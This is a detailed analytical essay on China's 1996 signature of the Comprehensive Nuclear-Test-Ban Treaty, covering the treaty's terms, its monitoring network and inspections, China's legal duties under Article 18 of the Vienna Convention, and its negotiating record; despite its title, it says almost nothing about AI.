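# China's signature of the nuclear test ban treaty, its monitoring stations, and what they suggest about its AI commitments

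## The test ban treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, for any purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and China signed it on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. China has not taken the later step of ratification, by which a state consents to be bound, and the treaty has yet to enter into force. Meanwhile, a body in Vienna has built most of the global sensor network the treaty provides for. China's conduct over these thirty years is also evidence about how much weight to give its signature on an agreement about artificial intelligence, under which governments would again need ways to check on each other.

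### What the treaty bans, and who has joined

The booklet *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) contains the official text. Its publisher, the CTBTO in Vienna, is formally a Preparatory Commission for an organisation that will exist only once the treaty is in force. Article I forbids each party to test a nuclear weapon by exploding it or to set off "any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions wherever it has jurisdiction, and may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other" cover the so-called peaceful explosions that American and Soviet engineers once wanted for digging canals and storage caverns. Ten years after entry into force, a review conference must consider, if any party asks, whether to permit underground explosions for peaceful purposes, but it could do so only by consensus and through an amendment that rules out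 military benefits. The treaty has no expiry date. A party may leave on six months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Article I sets no minimum size for a banned explosion, and the treaty nowhere defines a nuclear explosion. The usual reading is the zero-yield standard, which bans any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, though no clause in the treaty states this standard. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty, bases this reading on the negotiating record and on President Bill Clinton's zero-yield proposal of August 1995. Its director, Daryl Kimball, told a Russian forum that the five nuclear weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all understand the ban this way (Arms Control Association, *The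 CTBT at 30*, 2026).

The General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 after the negotiating conference in Geneva failed to reach consensus on it. Since then, Article XIV has kept the treaty from entering into force. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) ranks it as probably the most important article after the ban itself. The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states, the Annex 2 states, have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a background note in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, these states had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, and the drafters compiled the list from International Atomic Energy Agency data.

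Tonga became the latest state to join on 7 July 2026, which took the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, as the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) reports. Of the Annex 2 states, 35 have ratified and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* sorts the nine by how far they got:

| Position | States |
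|---|---|
| Signed, never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then revoked ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Russia's revocation took effect on 3 November 2023. In a letter included in the formal notice, the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023), Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov confirms that Russia remains a signatory and will keep taking part in the Vienna commission. Russia also promised to keep running its monitoring stations and sharing their data, according to a statement by Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO. It seems to have kept that promise. Russia hosts 32 of the network's facilities, and the last of them was certified in December 2023, a month after the revocation. A state can evidently weaken its legal commitment to this treaty while increasing its technical cooperation with the monitors. Nine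 ratifications are still missing, so China's alone would not bring the treaty into force.

### Full tests, very low-yield tests and subcritical experiments

A nuclear weapon works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium or plutonium, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these may split other nuclei. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, every chain dies out. At 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows very fast until the material blows itself apart.

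If we simplify by taking *k* to be exactly 2, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, and about eighty doublings release the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. Stopping the reaction 24 doublings sooner divides the yield by 2 to the power 24, or about 17 million, leaving about one kilogram of TNT. The physics therefore has no natural boundary between a large test and a tiny one. It does have a boundary at *k* = 1, and the zero-yield standard follows it.

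A full test explodes a weapon, or a large part of one, with a yield that may range from hundreds to millions of tons of TNT. A very low-yield test uses too little material, or compresses it too weakly, for the reaction to get far. The reaction still sustains itself for an instant, and the yield may be a few kilograms or a few tons of TNT. The zero-yield standard forbids such tests. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives drive a shock through plutonium, but *k* stays below 1, so the chain reaction never sustains itself. Weapon scientists use these experiments to study how plutonium behaves and to check old warheads without breaking the ban.

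Full tests are hard to hide because the explosion sends waves through rock, water and air and creates radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO (2026) says its network detected all of North Korea's declared tests. It counts only ten occasions since September 1996 on which any state has tested, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. This count is good evidence about large explosions but weak evidence about small ones, because it would leave out any test that nobody noticed.

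A very low-yield test may release less energy than the chemical explosives that set it off, and a tunnel or steel vessel can contain its radioactive products. The main difficulty is that such a test, which violates the treaty, would look much the same from a distance as a lawful subcritical experiment in the same tunnel. The test differs in producing a burst of radiation from its chain reaction, which only a nearby instrument can register. So in 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Kimball approves of the idea and concedes that without inspections very low-yield tests "might go undetected".

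Floyd told Elena Chernenko in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that the network can detect an explosion of 500 tons or more, a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. The designers had aimed for 1,000 tons. He expects the threshold to keep falling but said that the network will never detect explosions near zero yield, because it was not built to. Stations close to a test site can pick up much weaker events. The 500-ton figure assumes that a state does not try to weaken the signal by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity.

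### The stations and the path of the data

The treaty's monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 337 facilities when complete, all at locations listed in the treaty. By July 2026 the CTBTO had certified that 307 of them meet the technical requirements. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) describe the network's design in *CTBTO*, a handbook chapter written mostly by the organization's own staff.

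| Kind of station | Number | What it records | Explosions it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves through the ground | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | Underwater |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for the human ear | In the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80, with 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | Any that leak into the air |

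The network relies mainly on seismic stations, since a state that wanted to cheat would test underground. An atmospheric explosion would scatter radioactive debris and produce a strong infrasound signal, and sound travels so well through the sea that 11 stations are enough to cover all the oceans. Thirty of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over an area up to 60 kilometres across. By combining their records, analysts can separate a weak signal from background noise and work out which direction it came from. Most of the other stations have a single site that records ground motion in three directions.

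Seismic waves alone do not prove that an explosion was nuclear. Analysts can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing the magnitude of its body waves, which pass through the Earth, with that of its surface waves. For the same body-wave magnitude, an explosion produces a smaller surface-wave magnitude. The depth of the event also helps. But a large mine blast is also an explosion, so these methods do not rule it out. Proof has to come from radionuclide stations, which look for fission products. Specialists can distinguish those produced by a test from those released by power and reprocessing plants. If the rock traps the fission products, the stations may never detect them.

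The host state owns and operates each station under the authority of the organisation's technical staff. The organisation therefore depends on the states it monitors, including China, for its data, and the engineering requirements are meant to allow for this. A primary seismic station sends data continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna over a dedicated communications network, with a delay of less than five minutes. Authentication procedures guard the data against tampering. The station also reports whether its clock is right, whether someone is running a calibration, and whether the vault door is open. The station or a national centre must keep at least seven days of data in case the link fails, and at least 98 per cent of the data should reach Vienna. Auxiliary seismic stations send data only when the Centre asks for it. These are minimum requirements, and a particular station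 may fall short of them.

At the Centre, software first discards signals that cannot be an explosion of interest, such as whale song, aircraft noise and the hum of ocean waves. It then matches detections from different stations to work out where and when an event took place and how large it was. Analysts review the results, and the Centre publishes them in bulletins that list earthquakes and mine blasts as well as more suspicious events. Signatories receive both the raw data and the analysis, whether or not they have ratified. After a suspected nuclear explosion, they receive its location, time, depth and magnitude within hours, and any radionuclide findings later. The Centre leaves it to governments to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty.

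### On-site inspection

If the sensors cannot settle what an event was, a party to the treaty may first ask another to explain it, and the other has 48 hours to answer. A party may also request an inspection based on IMS data, its own lawfully obtained intelligence (such as satellite images), or both.

The head of the organisation's staff informs the accused state within six hours of a request for an inspection, and that state has 72 hours to give its explanation. An Executive Council of 51 member states must decide within 96 hours of the request. Approval takes 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accused state may join the discussion but not vote. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They have 60 days to inspect, and the Council may extend this by up to 70 days. They need the Council's approval to drill.

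The inspected state may shield sensitive installations unrelated to the inspection, but not to conceal a violation. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. If it fails to correct a problem, the member states may suspend its rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations.

Nobody can order an on-site inspection under the treaty until it enters into force. In the interview with Chernenko, Floyd described a practice inspection then under way in Namibia, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were working with planted evidence and no nuclear material. When the United States accused China in February 2026 of a concealed test on 22 June 2020, which China denies, the United States could not request a treaty inspection of the site, and China could not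 agree to one.

### China's tests, 1964 to 1996

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, a desert site in the western region of Xinjiang where it has held all its nuclear tests. It tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, on 17 June 1967. China did not join the 1963 treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It first tested underground in 1969 but continued testing in the atmosphere until 16 October 1980, when it carried out the last atmospheric test by any country.

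China carried out 45 nuclear tests by the usual count, which is few for a major nuclear power. The Soviet Union carried out 456 at its Semipalatinsk site alone, according to the figure Floyd gave the General Assembly. China was also late to stop. It tested twice in 1995 and twice more in 1996, on 8 June and 29 July, while negotiators in Geneva were working on the final text. On the day of the last test it announced a voluntary moratorium, which it can end at will, starting the next day. It has declared no test since. Eight weeks after the announcement it signed the test ban treaty.

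## What signing without ratifying obliges China to do

Article I of the test ban treaty prohibits each "State Party" from carrying out nuclear explosions. China has signed the treaty but is not a party to it, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), a collection of treaty texts, still labels it "not in force". Article I therefore binds nobody yet. China has a moratorium on testing, but it can end that at will. A Chinese nuclear test today could therefore be illegal only under a more general rule about how states must behave between signing a treaty and joining it.

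### Article 18 and China's accession to the Vienna Convention

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, requires a state to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" in two situations. Paragraph (a), which applies to China, covers a state that has signed but not ratified, and the duty lasts until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party". Paragraph (b) covers a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". Kritsiotis quotes both paragraphs in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*.

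China acceded to the convention on 3 September 1997, almost a year after it signed the test ban treaty, according to the United Nations' depositary record, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 4 of the convention's text (United Nations, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1969) limits the convention to treaties that a state concludes after the convention has entered into force for it. On the plain reading, then, Article 18 does not apply to China's 1996 signature as a matter of treaty law.

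Article 18 may still apply to China's signature of the test ban treaty as custom, the unwritten law that arises when states follow a practice because they think the law requires it. When Ecuador joined the convention, it stated that where the convention merely writes down existing rules, those rules also apply to treaties signed earlier. Cuba listed signature and ratification among the subjects on which the convention codified custom. China recorded no view on the question. It declared that Taiwan's signature of the convention in 1970 was void, and it made a reservation to Article 66, which provides for courts and conciliators in disputes about the invalidity and termination of treaties. The reservation makes no difference here because Article 66 does not cover disputes about Article 18, so a state that wanted to sue China over a nuclear test would need some other route to a court.

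Most writers on the test ban treat Article 18 of the Vienna Convention as customary law, often without saying so. *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* (Koplow 2023) places both China and the United States under paragraph (a). The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, so the paragraph can bind it only as custom, and that custom would bind China too.

The idea has opponents in Washington. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, told a Senate hearing in September 2016 that, to his knowledge, the Senate had never accepted that a president's signature creates such a duty. His main concern was constitutional, as he feared that presidents would bind the country without the Senate's approval (transcript in Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution*, 2017). That is a serious argument in the United States,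 but it gives China no reason to deny the duty.

### The argument that a test would breach Article 18

Spelled out in full, the case against a Chinese test has five steps.

1. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, and this rule binds China.
2. China has not made clear that it will stay out of the treaty.
3. The duty has not run out in the thirty years since China signed.
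4. A nuclear explosion set off by a signatory would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.
5. The event in question was a nuclear explosion in the treaty's sense.

The obligation in paragraph (a) applies to China under customary law, as above, and there is little doubt that it still does. Koplow describes how a state can end the obligation by making clear that it will not join the treaty, which is often loosely called "unsigning". The United States did this with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court and with the Arms Trade Treaty, in each case by announcing that it would not ratify. China has made no such announcement about the test ban. In September 2016 it joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in a pledge "to strive for the Treaty's early ratification and prompt entry into force", which the CTBTO (2016) quotes. Ten more years without ratification, whatever the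 reasons, may make that pledge look hollow, but they do not amount to a clear statement that China will stay out.

It is less clear how explicit a statement has to be, and American practice has added to the confusion. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, yet the Clinton administration kept telling other governments that the United States was still under the duty. In 2008 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to Senator Jon Kyl that the duty had ended because President George W. Bush was not committed to ratifying the treaty, and that it would return only if the United States ratified. Bush never gave formal notice of this, according to Senator Benjamin Cardin. After Barack Obama, who favoured the treaty, took office, Rademaker asked the committee whether an international obligation could go on and off "like a light switch". If Rice was right, a letter to a legislator is enough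 to end the duty, and China's commitment under Article 18 lasts only as long as China says it wants to join.

The passage of time looks like the best objection. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has little prospect of entering into force, so one could well call the delay undue. But the limit on undue delay appears only in paragraph (b), which covers states that have ratified. China cannot use it unless a lawyer reads the same limit into paragraph (a), by arguing that a state that has only signed should not carry a longer-lasting burden than one that has ratified.

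There is a good case that the delay in the treaty's entry into force does not release China from its obligation. A signatory can leave at any time by saying that it will not join, so one that never does has little ground for complaint. A state that has ratified has already given its consent and needs some protection against waiting indefinitely. China would also be relying on a delay that it helped to cause, because its own ratification is one of the nine still missing. And in 2016, twenty years after signing, China was still describing nuclear tests in the language of Article 18.

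In a joint statement on 15 September 2016, China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France noted that any nuclear explosion, whether or not it tests a weapon, "would defeat the object and purpose" of the test ban treaty. This is the most useful single document on China's legal position. It mentions no minimum size or number of explosions, so for the five governments it closes off most of the argument that a single small test would do some damage to the treaty but hardly defeat it. Before the statement, that argument could have drawn support from the wording of Article 18. An earlier draft of the article, which the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) reproduces, would have required states to avoid acts "tending to frustrate" a treaty's object, but the final text has the stronger verb "defeat".

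Eight days later, the UN Security Council took up the statement in *Resolution 2310* (2016). Koplow writes that the entire Council endorsed the five powers' interpretation. This overstates it a little, because the resolution quotes and "notes" the statement, which is a good deal weaker than endorsing it. Koplow is also not a neutral observer. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, accused him of having written the playbook for binding the United States through the Security Council.

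Rademaker told the senators that a resolution creating legal obligations for all states would have two features. It would invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, and it would have an operative paragraph beginning with "Decides". Resolution 2310 does not mention Chapter VII, and it uses "Decides" only once, in the standard closing line that keeps a subject on the Council's agenda. Elsewhere it uses "urges", "encourages", "recalls" and "calls upon". It calls on all states to refrain from nuclear explosions and maintain their moratoria, and adds that moratoria lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" of a treaty in force. China could have vetoed the resolution but let it pass.

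In a similar passage, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 71/86* urges states not to test, to maintain their moratoria and to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but then stresses that "these measures" do not have the same permanent and binding effect as entry into force. A government looking for an excuse could use this difference in wording to argue that the Article 18 duty is merely political. The better reading is probably that the duty is legal but temporary, since a signatory can end it.

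If customary international law banned nuclear testing, the ban would bind China whether or not it had signed a treaty, and the argument from Article 18 would be unnecessary. Evans (2020), in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT?*, reports that lawyers broadly agree such a ban exists for tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He finds the matter uncertain for underground tests, the only kind China could plausibly hide, with scholars on both sides. Carlson (2019) calls it "disputable" whether the test ban has become custom. Rietiker (2017), in *The (Il?)legality of Nuclear Weapons Tests Under International Law*, sees a possible gap in the law and proposes to close it by bringing the treaty into force. Article 18 is therefore a firmer legal basis than custom for holding that China must not test underground.

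### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The last step in the argument depends on facts about particular events and on a definition of "nuclear explosion", which the treaty does not contain. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", almost the same wording as the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris across a border, so its parties had little reason to settle how small an explosion could be and still count. That question became important once negotiators set out to ban underground tests as well.

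Article I does not include the zero-yield standard that President Clinton announced in August 1995. It has only the old formula. The zero-yield standard rests on the negotiating record and on what governments have said and done since. Lawyers accept such evidence but give it less weight than the text. Evans follows the usual order in interpreting a different agreement, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. He starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and then uses the drafting record to support the result.

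That method favours the zero-yield standard for the test ban but does not prove it. The word "any" rules out a permitted size. The Security Council also describes the ban's effect as constraining "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", and that purpose gives no reason to exempt small tests that help designers. The argument is weakest on the word "explosion", because a government could maintain that an experiment in which the chemical explosives release far more energy than the plutonium is not a nuclear explosion in any ordinary sense, even if a chain reaction briefly sustained itself.

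State practice since 1996 partly fills the gap. The United States carried out 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and Russia reportedly began its own in 1998. The United States argues that these experiments are allowed because they cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. A government that makes this argument in effect sets the legal limit at the point where *k* reaches 1, and it would find it hard to defend an experiment of its own that reached that point. Evans considers it a defect of the treaty that it allows subcritical and computer-simulated tests, because nuclear powers can use them to maintain and improve their arsenals. He thinks the 2017 treaty's ban on developing nuclear weapons covers such work, but China has not joined that treaty.

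The evidence that China has publicly accepted the zero-yield standard is thinner than advocates of the treaty tend to suggest. The Arms Control Association's *Advancing the CTBT and Defending the De Facto Nuclear Test Moratorium* (2023) claims that all states parties agree that the ban applies "no matter what the yield". China is not a state party, so even if the claim is right it does not settle China's view. Kimball, the association's director, did include China in his remarks to the Russian forum, but he is an outsider reporting a government's position. China itself accepted in the 2016 statement that any nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty, but the sentence that the Security Council quotes from that statement does not define an explosion.

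So China is publicly committed against nuclear explosions of any size, but the evidence that it accepts the chain-reaction criterion for what counts as one is mainly secondhand. This matters for the American claims that China has broken the zero-yield standard, because China could deny having carried out a "nuclear explosion" while using the term more narrowly than the United States does. Nothing in the 2016 statement shows that China uses the term this way.

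### Duties that apply now and duties that wait

China has signed the treaty but withheld ratification, which would make the full commitment enforceable and open to inspection. Until it ratifies, its obligations vary a good deal from one subject to another.

| Subject | China's position before entry into force | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Must refrain | Article 18, as custom |
| Moratorium | May end it at will | China's own announcement of July 1996 |
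| Building stations and sending data | Has encouragement to do so, but no treaty duty | The signatories' resolution of November 1996; Resolution 2310 |
| Explaining a suspicious event within 48 hours | No duty yet | Waits for entry into force |
| Accepting an on-site inspection | No duty yet | Waits for entry into force |

Article 18 accounts for only the first row because it requires a signatory to refrain from certain acts, not to start carrying out the treaty. A state can leave a station unbuilt for years without committing an "act" that defeats the treaty's purpose. Whether Article 18 bars helping another country test is less certain. Article I will forbid such help once the treaty is in force, but the sentence from 2016 covers only explosions, so a lawyer would have to argue separately that helping defeats the treaty's purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition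 on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, goes no further than describing every signatory as legally bound to respect the treaty's object and purpose.

The monitoring stations have a different legal basis. On 19 November 1996, the states that had signed the treaty by then adopted a resolution creating the Preparatory Commission in Vienna. The Commission's work therefore does not depend on the treaty being in force, and signatories such as China can host stations and receive data as members. In Resolution 2310, the Security Council encourages host states to finish their stations "in a timely manner" and to send data to Vienna "on a testing and provisional basis" until the treaty enters into force. It also welcomes voluntary information about their progress.

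None of these phrases sets a deadline. If China takes ten years over a station, or interrupts its data for a month, it disappoints the Commission and may invite suspicion but does not break the test ban treaty. Carlson noted in 2019 that the monitoring network was 90 per cent complete but the treaty's legal status had not made similar progress.

### What Russia changed in 2023

Russia's revocation of its ratification shows how much a state can withdraw while staying inside this arrangement. Russia complained about the American failure to ratify and about activities at the American test site. It did not argue that entry into force had been unduly delayed, although paragraph (b) of Article 18 would have allowed that argument. As Koplow explains, Russia also did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause, Article IX, which like the rest of the treaty has no effect until entry into force.

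Neither the test ban treaty nor the Vienna Convention provides for taking back a ratification, as Russia did. But the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official records of most treaties among many states, has occasionally let a state do so before a treaty entered into force. Koplow expected the same to happen with Russia, and the United Nations did circulate Russia's notice.

The revocation moved Russia from paragraph (b) of Article 18 to paragraph (a). Koplow thinks it unlikely that the revocation also counts as an announcement that Russia will never join, which would have released it from the duty altogether. This is partly because President Vladimir Putin had spoken of seeking parity with the United States, which is still a signatory. Foreign Minister Lavrov's confirmation that Russia remains a signatory also supports this view. Koplow concludes that the revocation "most likely has no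 practical legal effect", and he seems right about testing, because the duty not to test that Russia had before November 2023 still applies.

The effects of Russia withdrawing its ratification are longer-term. Even if the other missing ratifications arrived, Russia would not become a party, and the treaty could not enter into force without it. Russia can also now leave more easily. A state that has ratified must first undo its ratification or show that the treaty's entry into force has been unduly delayed, whereas a signatory need only announce that it will not join. China has been able to leave this way since it signed in 1996.

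## Why China signed in 1996: the negotiators' accounts

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva whose members decide by consensus, negotiated the test ban treaty between January 1994 and August 1996. Chinese diplomats arrived with a long list of demands, dropped most of them and won two that still shape the treaty, while their government kept testing at Lop Nur. None of the main accounts comes from the leaders in Beijing who decided to sign, so their reasons have to be inferred from what the delegation asked for and gave up, and from four writers, some closer to the talks than others.

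### The witnesses and their interests

The account closest to the negotiations comes from Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel in the Chinese army. She was a negotiator and technical expert on the Chinese delegation and attended its meetings on verification, according to the biographical note in Zou (1999), *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*. Her study of the talks was published in 1998 by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), and CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* summarises it. Zou was in a position to know where the delegation had refused to compromise. But she was also a serving officer in the army's armaments department and unlikely to contradict her government in print, so the reasons she gives for the signature are best read as the official ones.

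The fullest narrative is *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009). Rebecca Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of British non-governmental organisations and later recorded an interview with Sha Zukang, the ambassador who took over the Chinese delegation in 1994. She did not attend the private meetings of the five nuclear powers, so she relied on what delegates told her about them. She had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's campaign against nuclear testing, and she tends to give public pressure a good deal of credit.

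The other two are scholars who took no part in the negotiations. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in international security bodies to test a theory about how states change. Jeffrey Lewis studied China's nuclear forces to infer the beliefs behind them.

### Which explosions to ban

In early 1994 the other four nuclear powers hoped the treaty would still allow some very small tests. According to Johnson, the United States wanted to allow yields of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China declined to name a figure. It proposed a ban on any nuclear weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy", and it wanted clear definitions because it feared that more advanced nuclear powers would exploit loopholes to improve their weapons.

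On paper this was the strictest position of the five. Read literally, it would have banned even subcritical experiments, in which some nuclei do split. But it covered only weapon tests, so it would have allowed other nuclear explosions. Diplomats also understood that if the five agreed on a permitted yield after all, China would want a high one, perhaps 500 tons. That figure comes from closed meetings and deserves some caution.

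France and the United States accepted a zero-yield ban in August 1995, and Britain followed in September. By the end of March 1996 China had agreed to the Australian wording that became Article I and withdrawn its own phrase about releasing nuclear energy. According to Johnson, China did so because the negotiators now seemed to agree that the Australian wording meant zero yield. This account is better evidence that China accepted the zero-yield standard than later assurances from campaigners, since it concerns a specific concession at a specific time, but it is still an observer's description of China's reasoning. The phrase China withdrew would have made the treaty's text more explicit.

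### Peaceful nuclear explosions

China wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as mining and energy. Sha argued that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per person could not give up a promising technology forever. China offered to limit the right to the recognised nuclear powers, under strict international monitoring.

Opponents objected that a device for digging a canal is essentially indistinguishable from a bomb. Hardly any other government supported China. At the conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the spring of 1995, 41 states co-sponsored an Australian paper questioning the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. India made matters worse by proposing an amendment to extend the right to conduct them to states that had already carried one out. India said that its own 1974 explosion was peaceful,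 so the amendment would have given it the same right as China.

In February 1996 Iran proposed a compromise draft treaty that would have let four fifths of the member states approve a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances. Several delegations liked this until campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the clause to justify years of research. Within the group of five, China then offered to accept the Australian wording if the treaty gained a second article allowing peaceful explosions by consensus. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, tabled a draft on 28 May that did not include this article.

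China gave way in stages. On 6 June Sha said China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. On 18 June China asked that review conferences automatically reconsider the ban. Canada, which opposed peaceful explosions, then helped the Chinese delegation find wording the others could accept, and Ramaker put it into his draft of 28 June. Under that draft, reconsideration would not be automatic, and allowing peaceful explosions would require consensus at a review conference and again at an amendment conference.

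China retreated almost completely from its demand. Most delegates had assumed from the start that the demand was a bargaining chip, and the outcome fits that view. Johnson is less sure and leaves China's original motive open, because China put so much effort and prestige into the demand that by June 1996 some delegates feared it would wreck the treaty.

### National intelligence and the vote on inspections

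China wanted the treaty's own monitoring network to include satellites, along with sensors for the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion. Like India and Pakistan, it also opposed letting a government use its own satellites and other intelligence as grounds for an inspection. These demands were compatible because pictures from a common system would be available to every member, whereas a government with its own satellites could choose what to show and whom to accuse.

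China got neither of the things it wanted. In March 1996 Sha signalled that he was reviewing the demand for satellites and pulse sensors, and neither became part of the network. The final treaty allows countries to use national intelligence as grounds for an inspection request. Ramaker gave assurances on the record that the treaty contained safeguards against the abuse of such information, but this was much less than China had wanted.

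China did better on the number of votes needed to launch an inspection. Both China and the United States had treated inspections as an issue that could sink the treaty, and the Americans were anxious to avoid too many conditions. In early July the United States collected public declarations from other governments that the text of 28 June was final, but then reopened it with China. The two agreed on a threshold of 30 votes in the Executive Council, four more than a simple majority, and the rule went into Ramaker's last draft on 14 August. American officials believed that China's signature might depend on it. India was furious, because the same governments had told it that negotiations were closed.

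CISAC names the possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm to the end, so Zou and Johnson agree on this point despite being on opposite sides of the negotiations. China accepted a treaty that allowed foreign inspectors at Lop Nur, but it used its strongest leverage to make sending them harder.

### The entry-into-force rule

China's other firm demand, according to CISAC, was that every state able to test a nuclear weapon join before the treaty took effect. In practice this meant the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. China first proposed that the treaty wait until all members of the Conference and all states with nuclear reactors had joined. When the United States suggested that ratification by the five and some others might be enough, China called the idea political discrimination against the nuclear powers.

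Most delegations wanted a more flexible rule, such as a conference at which ratifying states could waive the condition. China, Russia, Britain and Pakistan rejected Ramaker's version of that proposal in June 1996. Senior Dutch officials told Johnson that China and Russia had warned Ramaker not to expect them to negotiate on any text without a strict rule. As a result, the treaty lists 44 states that must all ratify it before it takes effect.

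According to Johnson, China did not want India to gain the standing of a nuclear power or become a serious military competitor outside the treaty. Sha confirmed that binding the three states was very important to China, but he never called it a condition for signing, as he did with inspections and peaceful explosions. Nobody tested whether China would have walked out over the issue.

On 20 June 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form. China kept insisting that the treaty should not take effect without India's ratification, so when it signed in September it knew that the treaty would not bind anyone until India changed its mind.

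The rule was more likely aimed at India than meant to let China keep testing, though it also made signing easier for China. Some negotiators suspected at the time that China wanted the rule so that it could keep testing, because Sha had said that China would stop "once a CTBT has entered into force". But China began its moratorium on 30 July, without waiting for the treaty.

### Seven tests during the diplomacy

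Set beside the testing programme, the concessions came late.

| Date | China's diplomacy | Tests at Lop Nur |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1993 | Pledges to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996" | One |
| 1994 | Opposes an early complete draft | Two |
| 1995 | Defends peaceful explosions at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Two, the first on 15 May |
| Late March 1996 | Accepts the zero-yield wording | None |
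| June 1996 | Gives way on peaceful explosions | One, on 8 June |
| 29 and 30 July 1996 | Raises reservations about the draft, then announces a moratorium | One, on 29 July |
| 14 August 1996 | Obtains the 30-vote rule | None |
| 24 September 1996 | Signs | None |

The October 1993 test is the clearest case of outsiders exposing a Chinese test. VERTIC, a small British verification research group, identified it from seismic data and commercial satellite images and published the details within hours. China first suggested that the event was an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day. From then on it announced its tests itself. Johnson also credits the exposure with China's first public commitment to a treaty by 1996, but this is doubtful because she dates the pledge to 5 October, the day of the test and a day before the admission. China had probably prepared the pledge beforehand to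 soften the criticism it expected.

The test of 15 May 1995 had a yield of 85,000 to 110,000 tons, at least five times that of the Hiroshima bomb. China's military had planned it for early May, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference was still meeting in New York. Diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed they had persuaded China to wait. China tested four days after the conference agreed that the nuclear powers should show "utmost restraint". If the diplomats' claim is right, international opinion in 1995 could delay a Chinese test by a couple of weeks but not stop it.

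### The declaration on signing

China attached a declaration to its signature. It supported a test ban as a step towards the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and promised to actively promote the treaty's ratification and entry into force. It called on the major nuclear powers to abandon nuclear deterrence, cut their arsenals, bring home nuclear weapons stationed abroad and promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It also opposed space weapons and missile defences that would upset the strategic balance.

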